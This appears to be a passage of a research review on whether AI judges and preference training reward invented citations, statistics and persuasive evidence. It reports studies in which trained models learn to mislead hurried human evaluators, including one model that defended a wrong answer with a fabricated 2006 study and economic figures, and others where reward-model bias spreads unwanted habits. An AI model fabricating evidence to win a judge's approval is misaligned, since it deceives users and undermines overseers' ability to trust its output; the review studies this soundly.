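Most of these experiments compare citing an authority with citing none. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) also varies the source's prestige. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts, each of which gives a language model a true or false claim with a real or invented citation. The citations name 480 journals and other venues in four tiers of prestige, based largely on published journal rankings. The venue's prestige made hardly any difference to how often the seven models tested made errors.

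This is weak evidence against the idea that a policy would earn more reward by inventing a paper in *Nature* than one in an obscure journal. The experiment puts the citation in the user's prompt and measures whether the model's reply is accurate, not which of two answers it scores higher. A model might accept claims from both journals equally often and still give a higher score to an answer that cites *Nature*. The experiment also compares only journals, so it leaves open whether "a Stanford study" scores higher than "a study".

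The benchmark's other results show that a citation can make a model less inclined to believe a claim. When the claim was true, an invented citation raised the error rate in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. When the claim was false, an invented citation raised the error rate in three models by up to 4.6 points, lowered it in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini by between 6.5 and 13.9 points, and barely changed it in DeepSeek V3.2.

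Khurana and colleagues suggest that the citation leads those three models to examine the claim more closely. But closer examination should also have helped with true claims, where the same three models had the largest increases in errors. A simpler explanation is that the citation made them more likely to reject any claim it accompanied, which would help with false claims and hurt with true ones. This explanation assumes that most errors on true claims were rejections, but the error label could also cover other mistakes, such as false statements about the source.

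Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, which suggests that the models were not simply detecting fake ones. They may have learned that people who ask about a simple statement with a citation attached are often trying to trick them.

### Why the experiments disagree

In Zhou and colleagues' test, invented authority led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misjudge only 3% of the cases it had first judged correctly. The later Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 21% of Yin and colleagues' pairs. Newer models are unlikely to be more easily misled, so differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap.

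One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues discarded every pair in which a strong Gemini model no longer agreed with the human raters. Some of those edits had presumably changed which response was actually better. In other pairs, the fake authority may have fooled Gemini, and those pairs are the most likely to fool another strong judge. Yin and colleagues didn't use such a filter, though they checked 50 examples by hand and found that the edits kept the original facts.

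The tests also differ in how hard the original choice was. TruthfulQA's incorrect answers are common misconceptions, so a judge may already lean towards them and need little persuasion. In HelpSteer3, one answer is often plainly better. Ye and colleagues' control figures show the effect of difficulty. Their judges repeated their verdicts at least 97% of the time on factual questions with a clear winner, but only 86 to 93% of the time on the ordinary preference pairs used in the authority test.

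Neither reason explains why references hurt an answer in Feuer and colleagues' experiment, where the form of the evidence probably matters most. A sentence that begins "According to a 2024 Stanford study" is part of the argument, so discounting it requires doubting the study. A list of loosely related works at the end of an answer is easy to dismiss. The number of references may matter too, since Feuer and colleagues added at least five to each answer in their second attempt, while Yin and colleagues added one or two.

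The judges also had different tasks. Yin and colleagues asked which answer was factually correct, and a cited study is relevant to that question. In their main instructions, Feuer and colleagues also asked about conciseness and style, and a string of references is more likely to be a fault on those criteria. A judge that has to explain its choice may also be more likely to detect that the references add nothing to the answer than one that is only allowed to name the winner.

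The findings could all be true of a single judge, which might prefer an answer that cites one plausible study to an answer that cites none, dislike a string of references that add nothing to the answer, and ignore the difference between two journals. The AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested were similarly inconsistent, penalising wrong publication years but not citation numbers that matched no source. An experimenter could test this by giving one judge the same answers with a single invented study, with a list of real but irrelevant works, and with neither.

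Citing a single plausible study matters most for training, because if seven references lower the score and one raises it, the policy will learn to add one. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges may still be vulnerable to this kind of cheating if it is precise enough.

### Warning the judge, or retraining it

The easiest remedy is to warn the judge about the problem. Yin and colleagues told it that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer without sources may be right. They also tried having the judge give a verdict, review it for signs of bias, and decide again. For comparison, they used a small model that other researchers had trained to detect other kinds of bias in judges' decisions. The table shows the share of correct choices on the pairs with invented citations.

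| Judge | No help | Separate bias detector | Judge reviews itself | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 61.8% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, it corrected 62 with the warning and 28 with self-review.

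When self-review failed, the judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that its earlier verdict had been unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. The judge therefore already had the information it needed to choose correctly but didn't use it. Similarly, Ye and colleagues had found that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could each identify authority bias in 84% of cases when asked to look for it.

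These gains are hard to interpret because the answer with citations was wrong in every pair, so a judge that always voted against citations would have scored 100%. The warning pushes judges in that direction by telling them to ignore the "presence or absence of references". Yin and colleagues didn't test the warned judges on pairs in which the correct answer had a genuine supporting citation. If the warning made judges indifferent to all references, using it to label preference data would remove the reward for finding real sources along with the reward for inventing them.

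A reward model doesn't follow instructions in this way, so He and colleagues retrained theirs. They took pairs from a public preference dataset, left the better answer alone, and had GPT-4o add one of the discovered features to the worse answer. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the feature was present and that the better answer was still better. This produced between 528 and 811 new pairs for each of three reward models. They mixed the new pairs with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward models further on the mixture. As a control, they trained other copies on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

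On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to various kinds of reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. The control copy reached 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from extra training of any sort. The special pairs made more difference on the test that Zhou and colleagues built, where RM-Mistral-7B rose from 69.0% to 74.5% and the control reached 70.1%. A second model, FsfairX, showed much the same pattern. The third, from the Skywork V2 series, started out more robust and gained about one point on each test. Scores on a general test of judging ability rose or fell by less than two points.

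On Zhou and colleagues' test, He and colleagues report only overall results, with no separate figure for citations or for numbers. The retrained models may have improved mainly on length and formatting, where they had more room to improve.

Their training pairs have the same weakness as the warning, because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. A reward model could learn to penalize a stated confidence range even when the range is accurate and useful. Teaching it the difference would require pairs in which the answer with such a figure deserves to win, and someone would have to check the figure. A later section covers judges and rewards that include this check.

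## Training experiments

The evidence so far concerns readers, judges and reward models. Testing whether a model picks up a judge's preferences requires using those preferences to train the model or select its answers, then measuring what changes. The four experiments below do this, though none rewarded citations as such. One planted a preference for bold text and lists, and another tracked the spread of the word "AI", so both bear on citations only by analogy. A third selected replies for their power to change political opinions and counted the factual claims in them, which is close to counting statistics. The last found invented evidence in a trained model's answers but did not count how often it appeared.

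### A few hundred pairs in favour of bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced how a preference planted in the training data affected the reward model and then the policy. They took pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and removed every example that contained the formatting being tested. Then they added a small number of counterfactual pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 more pairs of this kind. A reward model with no preference should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

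| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. That is very little data, but the design made the preference easy to learn. The planted pairs differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the choice, and Zhang and colleagues had deleted the formatting everywhere else, so no other pair contradicted them. In real preference data, citations appear in both winning and losing answers, and the two answers differ in many other ways, so a model would probably need a larger share of the data to learn an accidental preference for citations.

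The size of the bonus determines how far a policy will move, but neither these percentages nor the changed verdicts in Zhou and colleagues' tests measure it.

To measure how much training changes a policy's formatting, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer about 59,000 prompts five times each. A reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. They repeated this with four reward models. The planted pairs increased whichever kind of formatting they favoured. Every resulting policy used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even the one whose reward model had no planted pairs, so deleting a feature from the preference data doesn't stop training from spreading it.

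The bias also depended on whether training was offline or online. In offline training, the policy answers all the prompts once and then learns from the results. In online training, it answers one batch and learns from it before answering the next. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the same 60,000 prompts, using a starting model that formatted its answers less. After one batch of 20,000 prompts, the online policy was already about as biased as the offline policy was after all 60,000, and its bias grew further in later batches. If citations behave the same way, online training would be the greater risk for a model that seldom invents studies at first. An offline dataset would contain few invented studies to reward, whereas an online policy would invent more of them as it learned that they were rewarded.

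Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges and reward models favoured links, but did not train on links. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a link in 87% of pairs, counting ties as half. Five of the six other judges and reward models also favoured links, while the sixth chose the version with a link in only 27% of pairs. But the researchers found no human preference for links in public votes.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples of link bias, a user asked for sentences from reliable sources such as the *Guardian* or *Forbes* that contained the phrase "There are great options". The preferred answer contained one sentence about Spanish food, credited to the *Guardian*, and one about sustainable companies, credited to *Forbes*, with no date or link for either. The rejected answer was a refusal to quote them. This example is closer to a fabricated citation than to a formatting choice, but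 Zhang and colleagues do not discuss whether the quotations are real. If they are invented, a reward model trained on such pairs would learn to score a false source above a refusal.

They also tried to remove the bias by training the reward model to produce two scores, one that tracked the amount of bold text and the number of list items, and another that represented quality. This cut the preference for bold text from 89% to about 54% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54%, while the reward model's accuracy on a general test stayed roughly the same. Deleting every pair with either kind of formatting removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse.

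The same method should work on citations, because a program can count them as easily as list items. But ignoring citations could do more harm than ignoring bold text because, like the warnings to AI judges, it could also remove the reward for finding real sources.

### A word that came with better answers

Zhang and colleagues planted pairs in which the label always favoured the response with the formatting. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed that training can amplify a feature even if the judge penalises it, as long as the feature accompanies better answers.

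Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to respond in two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half the time it gave a good answer that mentioned "AI", and otherwise it gave a worse answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers made a preference pair from the best and worst answers to each prompt. When they showed GPT-4.1 similar answers with and without "AI", it chose the one without 79% of the time.

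In 41% of the preference pairs, only the preferred response contained the word "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A human survey produced similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. The reward model could not separate the word from the quality that came with it. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points.

Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation each raised the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The rise to 100% is about what the earlier amplification formula predicts, since at a β of 0.1 a bonus of 0.61 would raise a starting rate of 19% to about 99%.

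Citations could spread in the same way even if judges ignored them, as in the earlier example, where the answer with more citations won 55% of the time.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over as easily. Winning 55% of the time is a ratio of about 1.2 wins to each loss. In Hahm and colleagues' data the ratio is more than 300 to 1, and it is still about 34 to 1 in a version they call a weak correlation. In that version, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the word's share from 11% to 33%. When answers with and without the word were equally good, the word did not spread. Citations in ordinary preference data probably fall between equally good and 34 to 1, a wide range that these results don't cover.

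The word "AI" could also spread without any mistake in the reward model. Hahm and colleagues replaced their own reward model with four public ones, all of which gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-n sampling still made the word more common, because the reward models scored better answers higher and those answers contained it. With citations, this effect could be harmless or even welcome if the answers were better because the model had found real sources. But if a policy happened to attach invented references to its clearest explanations, it would also produce more invented references, even if only clarity were rewarded.

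To isolate the effect of the mistaken reward, the researchers used it to train two ordinary models that had never learned to pair the word with good answers. When answer quality was at its highest during training, the word's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These modest increases probably reflect the effect of a mislearned preference by itself better than the jump to 100% does.

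Hahm and colleagues also mixed their biased pairs into ordinary preference data and found clear amplification when they made up 5% of the total. Zhang and colleagues needed only 0.70%. The difference makes sense because a pair whose winner is both marked and better written is weaker evidence about the marker than a pair that differs only in the marker.

Collecting new preference data during training eventually slowed the word's spread. Over five rounds, the researchers had the judge rank answers from the latest policy, added the results to the data and retrained the reward model. The word spread rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth. By then nearly every new answer contained it, so it no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. The answers also improved more slowly in that round. A general habit of citing might stop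 growing for the same reason, though once every answer has a reference, judges could still favour the one with the more impressive reference.

Whether a starting model would ever bundle an unwanted habit with quality this tightly without deliberate training is a question the researchers leave open.

### Choosing the reply that changes minds

Bold text and the word "AI" contain no factual claims, so neither experiment could test whether training makes answers less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) could test this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* because they fact-checked the chatbots' claims. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part across three studies on political issues. Most discussed an issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of one side, and they rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. A comparison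 group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. They then used the fine-tuned model as a reward model for best-of-n sampling. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbot's own weights did not change.

With two open Llama models, this selection shifted opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points, added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The effects were smaller with commercial models. Selection had no measurable effect on persuasion in one study, and in another it added 0.80 points and about a third of a checkable claim per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's drafts are more alike, which leaves less to choose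 from.

In this experiment, the reward model only predicted opinion change, but training with it led the models to make more claims and less accurate ones. Training the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and hardly changed persuasion.

It is less clear that the extra claims were what persuaded people. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more opinion change, so 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model was probably selecting mostly for something else, unless the claims it favoured were far more effective than average.

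Stronger evidence about facts comes from the chatbot's instructions, for which the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral argument. Telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Under the facts instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. These figures imply that false claims rose from about two per conversation to more than nine.

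An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones, as they might be if invented figures were more striking. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary facts instruction. This was a weak test, though, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Conversations with more false claims also didn't change more minds, once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. They tentatively conclude that inaccuracy is a by-product. On this reading, listeners respond to the amount of evidence, and a model under pressure to supply more of it runs short of true claims. This fits the premise that the appearance of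 support is easier to produce than real support.

The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe differ only in their post-training. The newer version shifted opinions 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's methods are not public, so nobody outside the company can say whether preference training caused either change.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims, not all of which are statistics, and did not count citations separately. A bigger difference from ordinary preference training is that they rewarded persuasion, whereas a user may well prefer a useful answer that doesn't change their opinion. A chatbot instructed to win an argument is also probably more likely to pile up evidence than one meant to help. The experiment is good evidence that selecting for persuasion can make answers denser in facts and less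 accurate, but it supports the same conclusion about preference votes only by analogy.

### Evidence written for evaluators in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, comes closest to examining invented support. They trained models against imperfect rewards, then had people judge whether the models' answers were right.

In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. In the programming task, the model wrote a program and earned the reward if the program passed the two simplest of the available tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in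 a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. A typical problem came with 34 tests, so a program could earn the reward and still be wrong.

For the reading task, 35 experienced freelancers saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading the passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, so they could only search it for the relevant lines. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

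Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed how often people believed them:

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, all answers | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

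The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model was not simply failing on trickier questions. The evaluators were not making less effort either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The earlier calculation of when an invented reference raises the expected reward assumed that the judge's chance of catching it stays fixed. But with the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators withheld approval from 53% of wrong answers before training and only 30% afterwards. If the same happens with references, inventions that would have lowered the expected reward at the start of training could raise it later.

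Some of the wrong answers came with invented support. One question asked whether redirecting funds to open-access journals would improve publications or increase publishers' funds. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning about subscriptions and fees. After training, it defended the same answer with what it presented as quotations, including a 2006 study by two named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed, saying that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. Wen and colleagues call the statistics fabricated, but they do not print the original passage alongside them, so readers can't check this. Even if the figures were genuine, they would be irrelevant because they do not measure publishers' income.

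The trained model also selected real text to support its case. Asked whether some characters in a story were robots or aliens, it wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines from the story as evidence. The untrained model had also quoted the story to support the same wrong answer, but its evaluator noticed that the quotation didn't rule out robots, while the trained model's evaluator was satisfied.

These examples were selected, and no count accompanies them. Wen and colleagues report that both versions of the model tended to fabricate evidence, and that the untrained model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Training appears to have made the fabrications more convincing. Counting only the number of fabrications before and after training might therefore miss the change that mattered most to the evaluators.

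### The passage that the model and its judge couldn't see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In most cases, the shortened passage no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

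The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't distinguish its guesses from informed answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could raise its reward only by arguing better for whichever answer it gave, not by choosing more carefully between the two.

They then repeated the run that used the Chatbot Arena reward, but showed the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model that could take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they hid the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy ended up much lower. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing passages don't fully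 explain the original result.

In another change that bears directly on citations, the new instructions told the policy that a program would check each quotation against the story and label it verified or unverified, and that unverified quotations would count against the policy. The corrected experiment gave the judge both access to the source and a check on the quotations. Chandna and colleagues did not test the two separately, so their result can't show how much the quotation check contributed.

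Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, and they acknowledge having "only partial empirical evidence" that their fixes overturn the findings. They are less confident about the programming task. The code for that task cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

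In reply, the original researchers defended both choices. They said that popular training software often shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explains this. The defence seems reasonable for the reward model, since real raters often can't check. It is weaker for the policy, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document has no reason to hide most of the document from the model.

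Evaluators did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers, and nobody has shown otherwise. The critique undermines only the explanation that ordinary RLHF was responsible. The reading results support the narrower claim that a policy that lacks the facts, trained against a reward model that also lacks them, can learn to argue more convincingly without becoming more accurate.

Those conditions would be a bug in most uses of RLHF, but they are close to normal for a chatbot that writes references from memory, since the policy often can't recall the source and a text-only reward model can't open it. The experiment is therefore more relevant to invented citations than to RLHF in general. It probably still exaggerates the danger, because a chatbot can correctly answer many of the questions people ask it, while this policy had to guess at most of the questions it was given.

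## Comparisons of released models

The training experiments mostly used custom rewards, so they can't show what ordinary post-training has done to the models people use. Some developers publish their models at several points in training, so anyone can ask a base model and its later versions the same questions. But each stage of post-training changes many things at once.

### Nine hundred questions about sources

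The most detailed comparison of this kind is by Naboulsi, who published the hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medical research. In each domain, 100 questions have a well-known source, 100 have a real but rarely cited one, and 100 have none. For this last group, Naboulsi made up the works and searched several databases to confirm that nothing similar existed.

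The main analysis used twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They belong to three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a version trained on supervised examples, that version after further training with direct preference optimisation, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers.

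A language model extracted the citations, a program looked them up in databases, and an AI judge with web search checked those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. Answers without citations counted as not fabricated, so a model that never cited anything would get a perfect score.

Naboulsi reports most results as both registered and corrected figures. The original plan accepted any citation that the databases matched, but a hand check of 20 such citations found that 8 were fabricated. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of the matched citations and called 1,836 fabricated. Only the corrected figures include these verdicts. Figures below are corrected unless marked otherwise.

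### Supervised examples or preference training?

According to the study's regression, fabrication on questions with obscure sources rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. Across all questions, the raw rate averaged over the three model families rose from about 7% to about 47%.

The table shows the raw rates by stage. For each family, the third row is the second row divided by the first, which is roughly the share of answers with citations that contained a fabrication.

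| Family | Share of answers | Base | Supervised examples | Preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | With a citation | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| | With a fabricated citation | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| | Fabricated, among those citing | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | With a citation | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| | With a fabricated citation | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
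| | Fabricated, among those citing | 48% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | With a citation | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| | With a fabricated citation | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| | Fabricated, among those citing | 62% | 62% | 65% | 64% |

Between 60% and 68% of the rise occurred during training on supervised examples, and about a third during preference training. The last stage added almost nothing. In the Tülu models, that stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which would do little to reward adding references.

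Most of the rise happened before preference training, and Naboulsi concludes that the final preference step does not explain it. But preference training still added 12 to 15.5 points in every family and raised the odds of a fabricated citation by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. In the earlier amplification formula, a factor of 1.8 at a β of 0.1 corresponds to a bonus of only 0.06, or a judge who picks the answer with the cue 51 or 52 times in 100. A preference that slight would be very hard to detect in votes. The calculation is only an illustration, because preference training may also have made the answers longer or more obedient, and either change could increase the number of citations.

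The supervised stage isn't clear evidence against the reward argument either, because developers often take supervised examples from existing chatbots. If those chatbots had already been through preference training, the examples could pass on habits that judges rewarded. The study provides no evidence of where the examples came from.

The third row for each family shows that in OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabrication before post-training as after it. In the larger Tülu 3, citing answers also averaged about 1.6 citations after post-training, up from about 1.3, so the chance that any one citation was false probably fell. Only the smaller Tülu 3 became clearly less reliable when it cited. Post-training mainly taught these models to cite, which the base models rarely did. This fits the view that false references come from imitation and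 poor recall, and that later training increases the number of both false and real ones.

The comparison is rough because the base models' answers rarely included citations, so the few that did may come from an unusual mix of questions and prompts.

### When the prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from prompting the same models with and without a request for at least two academic citations. In the regression estimates, the request raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or 33.5 in the registered figures.

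The fall in the base models is no sign of honesty, since they mostly stopped citing.

A second analysis added three checkpoints: Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 72B. The rise in post-trained models was almost the same, from 35.2% to 74.9%, but the difference from base models shrank to 41.5 points because of the Qwen base model. When asked for citations, it went from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi has no explanation for this. The model may have seen a lot of chatbot-style text before its official post-training began, in which case "base" is a poor description of it.

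A longer answer has more room for false references, so a third prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated references in 45.5% of these answers, 28.4 points less than when the prompt asked for citations. The registered gap is 12.6 points. Both figures are well above the 5-point threshold that Naboulsi had set in advance for concluding that the request for citations matters in itself. The exception was the unanswerable questions, where the request for length produced more fabrication than the request for citations (68.1% against 60.8%), although these rates include the base models, which had mostly stopped citing sources when asked for citations.

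The counting rule exaggerates the effect of asking for two citations. If each citation had an even chance of being invented, 50% of answers with one citation would contain a fabrication, compared with 75% of answers with two. The regression on fifteen checkpoints gives a rough check. The request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Holding the number of citations fixed reduced that ratio to 2.3, so much of the effect comes from models giving more citations when asked for them.

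Instruction-following alone could still explain these results. The study can't show whether post-trained models give false references without being asked, because even its bare questions were about particular works and so invited a reference.

The fourth prompt included a sentence saying that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across all twelve checkpoints, this reduced fabrication from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable questions and from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure ones. Poor recall can explain why a model has no real source, but whether these models made one up depended largely on that instruction.

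### The prediction that failed

With twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast per stage on questions with obscure sources as on questions with well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). This did not confirm Naboulsi's prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a real work exists but the model probably can't recall it.

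That null result was weak at first because Naboulsi lacked the computing power to run all 23 planned checkpoints and ran only twelve. With twelve, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size, below its 80% standard. Naboulsi noticed the shortfall only after seeing the result, but set a rule for adding three checkpoints before collecting any of their answers. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detecting the effect was 83%, or 69% under the stricter threshold that accounts for multiple tests. The ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, so the rise was, if anything, smaller on obscure questions.

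The prediction is therefore probably wrong for these models, but this only somewhat weakens the reward argument, because judges who never check would produce a broad rise like the one in the table. A general habit of obeying requests would also produce a broad rise, so the rise doesn't favour either explanation.

### What a model's internal state reveals

In a third experiment, Naboulsi tested whether the internal state of the smaller Tülu 3 differs between real and fabricated citations. The experiment used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fabricated citation as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

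A probe trained on true and false general statements scored 0.95 on further statements of that kind but only 0.43 on citations, which is no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 0.89 on citations from questions it had not seen. A measure of each question's difficulty scored about 0.52, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result.

If the language models that developers turn into reward models contain the same kind of signal, preference data from judges who check citations could teach a reward model to penalise invented references more than real ones, even when it cannot access the sources.

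The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one small model, compressed to fit on a consumer graphics card, processing its own citations. The probe may also have partly learned to recognise questions that have no real source, since most citations in answers to those questions are presumably false. Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows which of its references are fake.

### A scoring model that counts citations

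For the fourth experiment, Naboulsi built a model that scored answers on four surface features of their citations: number, adherence to a standard format, and the plausibility of the author names and venues. It scored the final OLMo 2 release higher than the OLMo 2 base model in 86% of pairs. Naboulsi takes this to show that a careless evaluator would reward the version that fabricates more.

Naboulsi trained the scoring model on Tülu 3 answers, half of them post-trained, and mentions no votes or ratings. The model apparently learned to recognise post-trained answers. If so, the 86% figure mainly shows that post-training made both families cite more, and it provides little evidence of what people or AI judges prefer.

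Naboulsi's unplanned follow-up is more useful. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. The scoring model was responding to the number of citations, and their format and plausible names added almost nothing. This result does not rule out the change that Wen and colleagues described, in which training made fabricated evidence more convincing but not necessarily more frequent.

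### How far to trust the measurements

The judge that decided which citations were fabricated was unreliable. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand and found that the judging process had caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and that 78% of the citations it called fabricated were. Naboulsi did all the hand labeling alone, so there is no measure of how often two careful checkers would disagree.

The judge also changed while the study was running. It classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of questions and models hardly varied. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. One test found a difference between prompts, but others did not. When the judge re-examined 500 citations, it changed about one verdict in six. This rate did not differ detectably between prompts, but the test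 could have missed a moderate difference because it had only about 62 citations per prompt. The absolute rates are therefore quite uncertain, but the rise between stages is too large for these errors to explain.

The judge was told to ignore whether a source supported the claim, so the study covers fabricated citations but not irrelevant ones. It also includes no commercial models. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed the reward. That seems right for the causal claim, but the stage-by-stage rates are fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that preference training made these models cite more often and that false references increased along with the rest.

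### References from memory in current models

The models in Naboulsi's study date from 2024. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released as late as May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% of the references matched no paper in four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

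The task was harder than it looks because, in 50 of the passages, the missing reference had itself been fabricated in the published paper. Models had no original to recall in those cases, although a real paper on the same point may have existed. Comparisons with early chatbots are also risky. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, but that study used a different task, writing short literature reviews.

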